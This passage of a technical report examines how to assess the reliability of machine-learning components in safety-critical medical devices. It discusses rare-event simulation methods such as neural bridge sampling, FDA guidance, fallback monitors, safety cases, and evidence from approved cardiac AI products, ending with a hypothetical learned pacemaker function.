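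Such a belief needs support, and Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers three sources: failure-free tests, the quality of the development process and formal proof. Zhao also limits the idea of perfection to "sufficiently simple software". A record of earlier successes gives limited support. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes in a row would justify only 90% confidence in the ninth product, and even then the maker would have to know that all eight had met a target as strict as this one.

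Assessors have no grounds to believe that a neural network that reads heart rhythms is fault-free, because a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous pauses in tests has faults. Salako and Zhao argue that nobody can expect self-driving software to be fault-free either, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Engineers can formally prove some properties of a network, such as that no tiny change to a given recording will alter its label. But to prove that the network recognises fibrillation, they would need an exact definition of fibrillation in terms of the recorded voltages. Makers use machine learning largely because nobody has written a definition that works well enough, and better proof tools would not supply one.

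Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) object more broadly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is "considered infeasible for AI and ML". In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they add that, from this perspective, engineers cannot assure that a learned component builds an accurate picture of the world from sensor data.

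Other researchers are more hopeful about using a weaker prior, which assumes a low failure rate rather than perfection. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) start from partial knowledge gained during development and verification, add operational data, and calculate the worst prediction consistent with both. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) tries to connect tests of a learned component to a numerical claim about the whole system, but warns against expecting definitive answers while the technology is changing quickly.

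Relying on a strong prior seems reasonable for targets around 1 in 1,000, where a maker might have several similar models with well-measured failure rates in real use. At 1 in 100,000 or below, hardly anyone has such records for learned components, so a strong prior would be mostly opinion. An assessor can test for this by asking the maker, before the trial begins, what result would change its mind.

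When the evidence doesn't support a reliability target, regulators can accept a less demanding one, as they did for the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software. The original target was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but according to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the new target based on the development process and detailed analysis of the code, and extensive tests after the reactor was licensed supported it with high confidence.

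## Using simulation and fallbacks where testing falls short

Engineers can manage with less testing by putting a simpler backup behind the learned component, as at Sizewell B, so that the component can be allowed to fail more often. They can also look for failures in a computer simulation, where they make rare conditions common and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for this. Either method can support a claim of a lower failure rate than direct testing can, but only if the backup doesn't fail on the same inputs as the component it protects, or, for a simulation, if it matches the patients who will use the device.

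### Why random simulation wastes runs

Suppose a manufacturer simulates nights of use of an automated insulin pump. Each run randomly draws conditions such as the size of the evening meal, the hours until breakfast, the patient's sensitivity to insulin and the error of the glucose sensor, then calculates the patient's glucose until morning. If the pump lets glucose fall dangerously low on 1 night in 100,000, nearly all the runs end safely, and each safe run does very little to improve the estimate of the failure rate.

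With $N$ random runs and a true failure rate $p$, the typical relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

Reducing the typical error to 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ runs, or 10 million for this pump. If each run took a minute, one computer would need 19 years.

The usual remedy is *importance sampling*. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and give each of those runs less weight. For example, if they simulate very large meals 100 times as often as patients eat them, each failure after such a meal counts as a hundredth of a failure. Engineers have to know which conditions are dangerous, because if they overlook a combination that causes most of the failures, the estimate will usually be far too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates also become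 less stable when failures come from several separate kinds of conditions.

### How neural bridge sampling works

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) describe a method that moves gradually towards the dangerous conditions and calculates the failure rate as it goes. It needs a *safety score* $f(x)$ for each set of conditions $x$, where higher scores are safer. For the insulin pump, the score could be the lowest glucose level of the night, and a failure could be any score at or below a threshold $\gamma$ of 54 mg/dL. Unlike a pass or fail result, the score shows how close a safe night came to failure.

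The method builds a ladder of distributions that lean further and further towards failure. On rung $k$, it multiplies the ordinary probability of each set of conditions by

$$\exp\bigl(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x)-\gamma)\bigr).$$

Conditions that cause a failure keep their full weight of 1, and the rest lose weight according to how safe they are. If $\beta_k$ is 0.1, a night with a lowest glucose of 64 has a weight of 0.37, and a night with a lowest glucose of 84 has a weight of 0.05. On the bottom rung $\beta_0$ is zero, so every night has its ordinary probability. The method climbs the ladder as follows:

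1. Draw 1,000 sets of conditions from the ordinary distribution, simulate them and record their scores.
2. Choose the next $\beta$ so that the total weight falls to about 30% of its previous value.
3. Resample: draw 1,000 sets from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their new weights. Near-failures get copied and very safe nights tend to disappear.
4. Change each copy a little, several times over, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that keeps the whole group faithful to the new rung. The copies would otherwise remain identical.
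5. Estimate the ratio of the new total weight to the old one, using the samples from both rungs.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a large share of the samples are failures.

The failure rate is then the product of all the ratios and the share $q$ of failures in the last group:

$$p = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\times\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\times\cdots\times\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}}\times q,$$

where $Z_k$ is the total weight on rung $k$. With nine ratios of 0.3 and half of the final samples failing, $p$ is $0.3^9 \times 0.5$, or about 1 in 100,000. None of the ten numbers in that product is small, so 1,000 samples are enough to estimate each of them reasonably well.

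Step 5 works best when neighbouring rungs overlap. The method is called "neural" because it uses a neural network to reshape the samples from each rung towards a standard bell curve, which increases the overlap. The moves in step 4 use the slope of the safety score to find worse conditions faster. When a simulator cannot supply slopes, engineers can fit an approximation to it that takes less computation and use the approximation's slopes instead.

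Neural bridge sampling's advantage over random sampling grows as failures become rarer. When the failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, random sampling needs about 1,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy. Sinha and colleagues calculate that neural bridge sampling needs about four times as much computation.

### What the experiments found

The 2020 experiments covered an artificial mathematical problem, a toy car that has to climb a hill, two designs for a landing rocket and two learned drivers in a racing game. None involved a medical device. Both methods in the table had the same number of runs, and the typical error comes from ten repetitions.

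| Simulated system | Failures per million | Runs | Typical error, random sampling | Typical error, neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 3.6 | 111,000 | 109% | 7% |
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 101,000 | 49% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 91,000 | 105% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 71,000 | 29% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | about 25 | 91,000 | 104% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | about 9.5 | 101,000 | 98% | 35% |

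The gain was large for the first rocket and modest for the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupy an awkwardly shaped region of the possible starting conditions. To check their estimates for the car and the rockets, the researchers ran 50 million random simulations of each. They could run only 2 million for each of the two racing drivers, so the drivers' failure rates are less certain. On the artificial problem, random sampling was more efficient for failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

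The racing drivers show why average performance is a poor guide to rare failures. Driver A had a slightly higher average score than driver B, 903 against 899, but failed badly about 2.6 times as often. The hill-climbing car shows that a mathematical proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Other researchers had proved that the car's neural network would succeed from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it failed about 16 times in a million.

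More recent work has extended these methods to harder systems. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates in numerical examples for failure rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. They ran 2,000 random simulations over 26 hours and saw no collisions. They then trained two guided methods for 1,000 runs each and evaluated them for 300. One method produced collisions in 94.6% of runs, nearly all of them similar. The other produced nine collisions, which were more varied and more likely to happen in reality. The truck could not physically have avoided four of these.

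The 94.6% is the success rate of a search that deliberately added the sensor errors most likely to cause a crash, not a failure rate. The guided methods in this study found failures without estimating how often they would occur, so the only statistical bound on the failure rate, about 1 in 670, comes from the 2,000 random runs. Finding a failure is still useful because engineers can fix its cause.

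### Whether the simulation matches the patients

Neural bridge sampling assumes that engineers already know how often each set of conditions occurs. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between assumed and real conditions could lead to overconfidence. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) observes that testers of autonomous systems rarely have such an explicit model of what is likely.

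Estimates of very rare failures are especially sensitive to this assumption. For example, an implant might fail only when electrical noise exceeds a certain level. Its maker assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the dangerous level is 4.26 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the failure rate is about 5 in 100,000, and if it is 20% larger, about 19 in 100,000. The simulation would give 1 in 100,000 in every case, with the same small sampling error.

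From 500 independent recordings, a maker could measure the spread of the noise to within a few per cent, but would learn almost nothing about whether the bell curve still holds four standard deviations out, where all the failures occur. Better statistics don't help with this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers guarantees of accuracy for a limited number of runs, but such guarantees cover only the error in estimating the simulator's failure rate, which may differ from the failure rate in patients.

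Warner and colleagues avoid part of the problem by simulating the largest sensor errors a specification allows, instead of measuring a particular sensor's errors. A sensor that meets the specification should then perform at least as well as the simulated one. A medical device maker could do this for the parts it buys or builds, but it cannot write a specification for patients' bodies or eating habits. For those, an assessor could ask the maker to repeat the calculation under several plausible distributions and use the highest failure rate.

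### Simulated patients as regulatory evidence

Automated insulin delivery provides the clearest medical precedent. The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations for digestion, glucose and insulin to predict how a person with type 1 diabetes will respond to a dose. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) says that the FDA has approved the simulator for preclinical trials, which come before tests on people.

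They used the 2008 version to study low glucose during an overnight fast, with meals and fasting times drawn from a US health survey. An early form of importance sampling found two to ten times as many low-glucose nights as random sampling did in 100,000 runs. This gain is useful but small compared with the best results for neural bridge sampling. The search also concentrated on overeating, so it could have missed other causes of low glucose.

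Their attempt to create new patients is more worrying. The simulator came with 30 sample patients, each described by 61 numbers. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to these patients and generated a million new ones, about 40% became dangerously hypoglycaemic without eating or taking any insulin, which does not happen in any real population. The researchers abandoned the model and instead made small changes to three of the original patients. This kept the simulated patients realistic but excluded most of the variety among real patients.

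Researchers still rely on small simulated groups. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tests a dosing method on 100 simulated adults in the latest version of the simulator. A group of 100 may be enough to compare average glucose control under two methods, but it reveals little about a reaction that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000, even if researchers simulate the same 100 people for more nights.

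The FDA accepts in principle that simulation can supplement or replace animal and clinical studies of devices that adjust treatment automatically, according to its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). This guidance covers devices such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines, and parts of it may apply to pacemakers. A maker can simulate everything, or connect the real hardware to a simulated patient, which can expose delays and hardware limits that a pure simulation would miss. The FDA generally expects the patient model used for evaluation to differ from the one used to design the controller. Otherwise, a mistaken assumption about patients could affect both the device and its test. The guidance has no specific recommendations on machine learning, so the FDA asks makers to discuss learned controllers with it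 directly.

A second document, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), explains how a maker should justify a simulation. In a webinar on the document, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) describes nine steps. The maker first states a specific question about the real world ("Is the device safe?" is too broad), then the role the model will play in answering it, and then the harm a wrong answer could cause. Next, the maker chooses the evidence, sets a goal for its quality, and explains why the evidence should be sufficient. The last three steps are to collect the evidence, judge whether it was in fact sufficient, and write a report.

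For the insulin pump, the question might be whether glucose falls below 54 mg/dL on more than 1 night in 100,000. A wrong answer could kill, so the maker would need strong evidence, such as a comparison between the simulator and nights recorded from patients whose data wasn't used to build it. The FDA doesn't specify how credible a model has to be, and its guidance covers only models based on physical or physiological principles, not standalone machine learning models. It therefore covers a set of glucose equations, but probably not a neural network that generates artificial heart recordings.

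The hardest step is comparing the simulator with real patients. A maker might record 500 nights and find that the simulator predicts them well, but if failures occur on 1 night in 100,000, those 500 would almost certainly include none. The comparison would therefore not test the simulator on the rare nights that determine the failure rate. Comparing milder events as well partly solves this. If glucose falls below 70 on 1 night in 50, the 500 nights should include about ten such events. A simulator that predicts 30 is clearly wrong, and one that predicts ten deserves somewhat more trust about the rarer events, though it could still be wrong about them.

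Simulation is more convincing for finding failures and comparing designs than for proving that a failure rate is very low. If two versions of a pump are tested on the same simulated patients, many of the same modelling errors affect both results and may partly cancel out when the results are compared. They can't cancel out this way in an estimate of an absolute rate, such as 1 in 100,000.

### Fallbacks

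The National Academies compare a vision algorithm that classified 97% of images correctly with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 1 in a billion. The algorithm's error rate is 30 million times higher, and the Academies conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot close that gap alone. They want engineers to expect the learned component to make errors and to design the rest of the system to prevent harm. In a car, for example, radar may detect an obstacle that the camera-based model missed.

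| Fallback | Example | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on output | An insulin pump has a maximum dose per hour | A harmful dose below the limit |
| Rule-based monitor | A simple formula blocks any dose that would be too large for the current glucose reading | An error caused by a false glucose reading |
| Safe mode | The pump returns to a preset rate when it loses the sensor signal | An error that the device does not detect |
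| Supervising clinician | An anaesthetist takes over from an automatic drug pump | An error that is too fast or too subtle to notice |

A fixed limit is the simplest fallback to verify because it works regardless of why the model made an error. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA suggests limits on the amount delivered at once, the total over time and the speed of any change. For example, an anaesthesia machine should never deliver a gas mixture with less than 21% oxygen. But because limits must allow every legitimate treatment, a dose within them that is right for one patient can still harm another.

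The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Lost signals and jammed pumps are faults in this sense. But a learned component can make a dangerous error while every part works normally, and an ordinary fault detector would not trigger the fallback mode then. The fallback mode must also be safe for the individual patient. A preset insulin rate that suited someone last month may be too high after a day of heavy exercise.

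Clinicians can catch errors that nobody anticipated, but automation makes this harder. The FDA warns that people may trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget skills they no longer practise. A device that works correctly can also hide a problem. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, an automatic pump may keep blood pressure steady by giving more and more medication, so the pressure alarm that would have alerted a nurse never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends showing the clinician how much treatment the device is delivering. A maker that relies on users to step in should test whether they do so in time.

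### The arithmetic of shared errors

If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and a monitor misses 1% of those errors, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any of the model's errors but, as with redundant programs, some inputs may be hard for both. Let $c$ be the share of the model's errors that the monitor always misses, and let $m$ be the share it misses among the rest. The combined failure rate is

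$$p_{\text{system}} = p_{\text{model}}\,\bigl[c + (1-c)\,m\bigr].$$

If the monitor always misses a tenth of the errors, the rate is $0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01)$, or about 1 in 9,200, nearly 11 times the rate without shared errors.

| Share of errors the monitor always misses | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
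| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 16,800 | 1 in 19,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

When 10% of errors are shared, making the monitor ten times better at catching the others hardly changes the result. Giving the monitor a different source of information would help more. In a heart device, a sensor that measures blood pressure or heart movement might detect a heartbeat when noise has corrupted the electrical signal.

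To measure the monitor's miss rate, the maker needs actual model errors. The monitor must catch all of about 300 errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. A model that errs once in 1,000 uses needs about 300,000 uses to produce that many. A failure-free test of the same length would show directly that the whole system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. Measuring the model's error rate and the monitor's miss rate separately therefore saves no testing unless the maker has an easier way to collect errors.

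The maker may be able to collect errors from stored recordings that experts have already labelled, from an older version of the model, or from a simulation that searches for failures. For example, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) connects open-source insulin software to simulated patients to develop monitors that predict hazards while the software runs. However, artificial errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A monitor that catches 99% of randomly altered doses may do much worse on the plausible doses that a model produces when it wrongly estimates a patient's condition.

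False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose the monitor also rejects 1% of the model's correct outputs. It then triggers the safe mode in about 1.1% of uses, with roughly ten false alarms for every real error. If the safe mode injures the patient once in every 1,000 activations, it adds 1.1 injuries per 100,000 uses. Added to the 1 in 100,000 that the monitor misses, this more than doubles the total. An assessor should count the harm the fallback causes as well as the harm it prevents.

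### Uncertainty and novelty detectors

A learned component could also help trigger its own fallback. The National Academies recommend that it report a *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that answers it gives a 99% probability are right 99% of the time. They also want a *novelty detector* to raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, and another detector to check that the device is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

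When a model's failure rate is moderate, its reported uncertainty can be very effective for deciding which cases a person should check. Suppose a model gets 30 of 1,000 heart recordings wrong, and 28 of those errors are among the 100 recordings it is least certain about. If a cardiologist reads those 100, the model makes only 2 errors in the remaining 900, and its error rate falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 450. Those 2 errors are harder to catch because the model was confident in its wrong answers.

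Novelty detectors have a related weakness. A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires, so it may represent a new type of input in the same way as a familiar one. If a rhythm classifier's training never required it to distinguish a heartbeat from the interference of a new kind of implant, it may represent both the same way. A detector that relies on that representation will then raise no alarm, which counts as a shared error in the formula above.

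Testing such a detector is also difficult because it requires novel inputs, which engineers will want to use for training once they have collected them. The National Academies suggest reserving some for testing. The measured error rate is then valid only if those examples represent the novel inputs the device will receive in use, which nobody can check beforehand.

The National Academies also propose changes to how makers develop these components. A maker would list the situations the device could meet and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors are more dangerous. Separate targets would address the problem of a good average hiding failures in a rare heart rhythm. A separate team would collect the test data, and the tests would also look for shortcuts, such as a model distinguishing bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. These changes wouldn't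 reduce the number of test cases needed for each situation. The report is mainly a research agenda and reflects practice at the end of 2024, when several of the tools it calls for, including general methods for calibrating complex uncertainty estimates, were still research problems.

### What a safety case adds

By this stage a maker may have trial results, simulations, tests of a monitor and assumptions connecting them. A *safety case* arranges these into an explicit argument that the device is safe enough for a stated use. It divides an overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example. The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

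Suppose the insulin pump's maker claims that its learned controller causes dangerously low glucose on at most 1 night in 100,000 among adults at home. Part of the safety case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The controller chooses a dangerous dose on at most 1 night in 1,000 | Trial nights and simulations | Simulated patients may differ from real ones |
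| The monitor misses at most 1% of those doses | Tests on errors that the controller has made | There may be few real errors to test |
| The preset rate is safe when the monitor steps in | Trial nights in safe mode | A patient's needs may have changed |
| The test nights resemble nights at home | Records of meals, exercise and sensor use | Illness and unusual exercise are rare in trials |

Setting out the argument makes it much easier to criticise. An assessor can see that the claim depends on the monitor's miss rate and can ask where the 1% came from. If the maker retrains the controller, the table also shows which evidence to renew. The first two rows need new evidence, because the new version may make different errors that the monitor is worse at catching.

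Doubts about the separate claims in the argument also accumulate. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A maker that wants 95% confidence in the overall claim generally needs more than 95% confidence in each of the four.

A safety case cannot make up for missing data, and the people who write it may look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the serious dangers it should have identified. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

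The makers of a learned component could easily do the same with a long record of good average accuracy. An assessor can guard against this by recalculating the numbers without each weakly supported claim. If nobody has measured how often the insulin pump's monitor misses the controller's errors, the evidence supports a rate of at most 1 dangerous dose in 1,000 nights, and the remaining factor of 100 is a guess.

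## Judging the evidence for a learned pacemaker function

As of early December 2026, no US-approved implanted pacemaker or defibrillator appears to let a learned component decide when to pace or shock, although one defibrillator worn on the skin does. The learned software sold for use with implants sorts recordings or predicts illness, and a clinician decides what to do about the result.

Recent reviews suggest that no such implant exists, but it is hard to be sure because makers keep the details of their sensing algorithms secret. Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026), in *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, describe software for implants that filters alerts, predicts heart failure and helps doctors choose patients, but none that controls pacing or shocks. Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future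 of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, call AI guidance of pacing largely investigational, but describe research on pacemakers that would adjust their own timing by trial and error.

New pacemaker features don't necessarily involve machine learning. According to Hodson (2026), in *Abbott Pacemaker Receives FDA Approval*, the main novelty of the Abbott device that the FDA approved in September 2026 is its length, 32.5 mm instead of 38 mm. Medical Device Network reports that Biotronik's Amvia Edge detects an MRI scanner and changes mode automatically, but a written rule can do that, so the feature isn't evidence of a learned function.

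### The wearable defibrillator

The exception is the Jewel, made by Element Science. The FDA approved it on 30 April 2025 for adults at risk of cardiac arrest who cannot have an ICD or refuse one. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes its detector as a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The detector labels each segment of the heart recording, a few seconds long, as shockable or not. After a set number of shockable segments in a row, the Jewel sounds an alarm, then delivers a shock unless the patient presses a button to defer it. A conscious patient can therefore prevent an unnecessary shock, but there is no comparable safeguard for an unconscious patient whose fibrillation the detector has missed.

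Element Science tested the detector on 701 recordings, each from a different person and collected separately from the training data. It missed 1 of 203 cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation and none of 133 cases of fine fibrillation. It labelled 3 of 100 flat-line recordings as shockable. These results met all the American Heart Association goals for external defibrillators, most of them easily. With one miss in 203 cases, the true miss rate for coarse fibrillation could still be as high as 1 in 43, at 95% confidence.

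The trial had no control group, which is common for such devices. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* counts 52 devices that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2023 based on comparisons with past results or fixed goals, 33 of them for cardiovascular conditions. The Jewel trial's goal was fewer than 2 unnecessary shocks per 100 patient-months. Among 290 patients, the rate was 0.357, with a 98% upper bound of 1.526. Those figures imply two unnecessary shocks in about 47 patient-years of wear, though the true rate could be as high as one every five and a half patient-years.

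Nine patients received a shock they needed, and eight of the shocks worked. Even if the detector missed no dangerous rhythm during the trial, nine detections out of nine would be compatible with a miss rate of 28%. In its summary, the FDA cites the small sample, the rarity of events and the use of machine learning as reasons for a study after approval. In its approval letter, the FDA (2025) suggests collecting at least 200 dangerous rhythms. If the detector catches all 200, the upper bound on its miss rate will be about 1.5%.

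That would fall far short of the target of 1 missed episode in 5,000 derived earlier for an ICD. The approval is still defensible because many of these patients would otherwise have no defibrillator on them when their hearts stopped. A patient who could have a conventional ICD would give up much more.

### Software that sorts or predicts

Medtronic's AccuRhythm filters the alerts from implanted heart monitors. In a large study that Antoun and colleagues cite, monitors with AccuRhythm produced 58% fewer alerts that needed no action than conventional monitors did. Clinics saved an estimated 559 staff hours a year for every 600 patients.

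The FDA cleared Abbott's equivalent for its Assert-IQ monitor in September 2025. It runs on the company's remote-care server and leaves the implant unchanged. One model checks recordings of atrial fibrillation, and another checks recordings of pauses. Recordings that a model classifies as false never reach the clinician. Innolitics reports that the pause model kept 99.2% of the true pauses and removed 90.6% of the false ones in test data from 1,498 patients, and that the atrial fibrillation model kept 97.3% of the true recordings and removed 81.0% of the false ones in data from 911 patients.

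The pause model therefore hides about 1 true pause in 125. The complete system still identified every patient with true pauses, and one clear recording can be enough for a diagnosis, so the hidden pauses matter less for that purpose. A pacemaker also has to detect whether the heart has really stopped beating, but it has to be right every time. If it failed to treat 1 pause in 125, a patient could faint while driving during that pause, and treating the next one would be too late to prevent it.

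Clinics can also add a second filter. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of software from the French company Implicity that checks the alerts left over after the monitor maker's own filter (Hodson, 2026, *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance*). Published studies found that the software removed up to 76% of false alerts. But a second filter can also hide more true pauses. If each filter independently hid 1 true pause in 125, the two together would hide about 1 in 63.

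Implicity's SignalHF estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized with heart failure in the next 30 days. It uses measurements that pacemakers and defibrillators already transmit, such as heart rate, activity and fluid in the chest. The FDA cleared it in October 2023. The predicate was software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *SignalHF (IM008)*.

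The supporting study looked back at 17,974 French patients with implants. That number overstates the test, because Implicity used 7,556 of the patients to train the model and 3,678 to validate it during development. The results come from the remaining 6,740:

| Measure | Goal, defibrillators | Result, defibrillators | Goal, pacemakers | Result, pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure hospitalizations detected | Above 40% | 59.8% (54.0% to 65.4%) | Above 30% | 45.9% (38.1% to 53.8%) |
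| Unexplained alerts per patient-year | Below 2.0 | 0.654 | Below 2.0 | 0.470 |
| Warning time that three quarters of correct alerts exceeded | 15 days | 35 days | 15 days | 37 days |

Sensitivity depends on the number of hospitalizations, which is even smaller. The widths of the intervals suggest roughly 280 hospitalizations among the defibrillator patients and 155 among the pacemaker patients. Some subgroups were tiny. For Medtronic pacemakers with one lead, sensitivity was 16.7% (interval 2.3% to 63.1%). Implicity conceded that this group missed the goals, but argued that these patients had no other warning system based on their device data. It counted Biotronik's one-lead pacemakers as passing, although their sensitivity of 29.4% was slightly below the 30% goal.

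These numbers may be good enough for an alert. A defibrillator patient would trigger an unexplained alert about once every 18 months, and a pacemaker patient about once every two years, which might mean a phone call and perhaps an extra appointment. When SignalHF misses a hospitalization, the patient receives the same care as they would have without it, unless a reassuring score has led a nurse to ignore other signs. SignalHF's results are also ordinary for this kind of software. Boston Scientific's *Using AI to predict and prevent cardiac emergencies* (2025) describes HeartLogic as the first FDA-approved predictive alert in an implant. In a study of 900 patients, HeartLogic detected 70% of heart failure events, with 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient-year, according to Gerlt and colleagues.

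The same evidence would be almost worthless for a control function. SignalHF missed four in ten hospitalizations among defibrillator patients and more than half among pacemaker patients. A clinician has weeks to weigh its score against symptoms, while a pacemaker has about a second to act. The study was also retrospective, and nobody treated a patient because of an alert, so it measured how well the software predicts but not the effects of acting on its predictions. The clearance reflects this by allowing SignalHF only to supplement other clinical information, not to direct therapy by itself.

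### How a learned function could enter an approved implant

A learned control function would probably reach patients through a premarket approval (PMA) supplement to an existing pacemaker. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices via original and supplement premarket*, found a median of 50 supplements per original approval of a cardiac implant. Manufacturers kept an approval in use through supplements for a median of 15 years, and 37% of the supplements involved a change to the device's design.

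They also found that of 64 supplements for significant changes that the FDA approved on the 180-day route between 2010 and 2012, only 15 (23%) included new clinical data. Many of the other changes may not have needed any, since bench tests can show that a new battery or connector works. A learned function is harder to test on a bench because its failures depend on the patients' signals. The figures are also old, and the FDA's caution over the Jewel suggests that it would want clinical data for a learned detector. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a given change to a pacemaker's software has been through a trial.

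Two defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, are the standard examples of how small changes accumulate, a risk that Rome described in Healio (2014). Their original approvals dated from the mid-1990s, and each had at least 80 supplements by 2012. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) note that Sprint Fidelis reached the market through a 180-day supplement and Riata through a real-time supplement, the route for minor changes. Doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls of 2007 and 2011, and investigators linked the leads to several deaths.

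Dubin and colleagues then studied 373 high-risk devices of all kinds, which accumulated 10,776 supplements between 2008 and 2021. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a recall in the most serious class. Sixty-one percent of the design changes went through the real-time route. The FDA attributed 21 of the 193 recalls to software design.

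This does not show that supplements cause recalls. Heavily used devices probably get more improvements and more complaints, and makers also file supplements to fix known faults. The FDA's database rarely connects a recall to the change that might have caused it. For example, it lists a 2010 change to a heart pump part and a 2012 recall because the same part was disconnecting, but does not link the two. An assessor of a learned function should therefore ask for the full list of supplements since the last clinical trial and find out which ones changed sensing, the leads or the model.

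### What device survival measures

Pacemaker manufacturers publish performance reports on the devices they have sold. These typically give the percentage of each model still working after one year, two years and so on, with separate figures that include and exclude normal battery depletion. The reports are valuable for choosing hardware, and a manufacturer may cite them to an assessor as proof of reliability.

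Pacemaker hardware is good. *Advancements in BATTERY longevity of cardiac implantable electronic devices from real‐world data* covers 3,540 patients who had their devices replaced between 2006 and 2023. Lead failure or trouble with the device led to 89 of the replacements, or 2.5%. This is a share of replacements, not a failure rate, because it leaves out patients whose devices were still working.

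Suppose a performance report shows that 99.9% of pacemakers of one model were free of malfunctions after ten years. That is about 1 malfunction in 10,000 patient-years, an excellent result for a battery, circuit and case. It would be very little evidence about a learned function added last month, because the old devices ran a different algorithm. Their years of use are evidence about the parts that stayed the same.

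Survival figures could also fail to show an algorithm's failures while they are happening. Makers confirm many malfunctions by examining devices that hospitals send back. If a model mistakes noise for a heartbeat and the patient dies, the pacemaker itself is still in working order, and nobody may think to download the recording. If the patient faints and recovers, the device is still counted as surviving.

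### A function that withholds a pulse

In a hypothetical pacemaker, a learned component classifies each electrical signal from the lead as a heartbeat or as noise. If it classifies the signal as a heartbeat, the pacemaker withholds its next pulse and restarts its timer. If it classifies the signal as noise, the timer keeps running and the pacemaker sends the pulse. The maker hopes to avoid a known weakness of ordinary pacemakers, which can mistake interference or signals from a damaged lead for heartbeats.

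The component can make two opposite errors:

| Error | Immediate effect | Patients most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It takes noise for a heartbeat | The pacemaker withholds a needed pulse | Those whose heart produces few or no beats of its own |
| It takes a heartbeat for noise | The pacemaker sends an unneeded pulse, which can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm | Those with a rhythm of their own, especially if their heart is already prone to dangerous rhythms |

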